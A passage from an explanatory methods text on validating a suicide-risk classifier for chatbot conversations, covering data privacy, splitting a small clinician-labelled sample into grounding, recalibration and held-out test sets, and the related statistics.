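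Privacy also limits outside checks. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers. The best available substitute is WildChat, a public collection from users who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Anthropic let outside research partners try out their analyses on WildChat before any analysis involved Claude users' data. Neither use shows that WildChat contains enough conversations with people at risk to test a suicide-risk classifier.

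### Dividing a small real sample

A developer with only a few real cases has to choose whether to use each one to make simulated users more realistic, correct a classifier's probabilities or test the finished system. Using the same case for two of these makes the results look better than they are. *The Average Patient* split its data when testing both prompts and classifiers. It took the example answer sheets from one half of the respondents and the comparison group from the other.

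Suppose a developer has 12,000 randomly chosen conversations from users who agreed to this use. Clinicians, who haven't seen any classifier's scores, find signs of risk in 120 of them (1%). The developer could divide them like this:

| Part | Conversations | With signs of risk | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 3,000 | 30 | Making the simulated users more realistic |
| Recalibration | 3,000 | 30 | Correcting probabilities and setting the threshold |
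| Held-out test | 6,000 | 60 | Measuring the finished classifier |

All of one person's conversations must go into the same part of the data. Otherwise, the classifier could do well on the test by recognising a phrase or private code it learned from that person's other conversations. The developer should also set the test data aside before anyone reads the rest for ideas.

**Grounding.** Clinicians turn the 30 risky conversations into profiles. Each profile records which symptoms are present and absent, what the person says openly, what they only hint at, how they write and how the conversation ends. The clinicians do the same for harmless conversations that sound alarming, such as those in which someone quotes song lyrics. They change identifying details, and a language model then generates many conversations from each profile.

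Thirty cases will reveal common behaviours but miss many rare ones. If a share *g* of people at risk do something, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *g*)<sup>30</sup>

That is 96% for a behaviour found in 10% of people at risk, but only 45% for one found in 2%. Other behaviours to add can come from published research and interviews with crisis-line workers.

**Recalibration.** The developer trains the classifier on the simulated conversations, then uses the second part to find the *a* and *b* that best correct its log odds:

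corrected log odds = *a* + *b* × original log odds

If *a* is −2 and *b* is 0.5, a message with an original probability of 95% gets a corrected probability of about 37%. Thirty cases are enough to estimate the overall odds of risk to within a factor of about 1.4, but they may leave *b* very uncertain. If so, the developer should use the scores only to rank conversations and not rely on any single probability. The developer also uses this part to choose the threshold, for example the highest one that catches 27 of the 30 cases.

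**Test.** The developer now freezes the classifier and its threshold and runs the classifier once on the third part. If it catches 51 of the 60 cases, its sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 92%. The clinicians' labels matter because a language model could mislabel the same cases the classifier gets wrong. Anthropic's guidance on building evaluations lists a lack of human validation as a common fault.

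The same test should include a second classifier trained only on the real conversations from the first two parts. If it does as well as the first, the simulated data added nothing. The developer should compare the two classifiers on both ranking and probabilities, since simulated data can improve one and harm the other, as in *The Average Patient*.

If the developer changes the classifier because of the result, the 6,000 test conversations become part of its development, so the next test needs 6,000 new ones.
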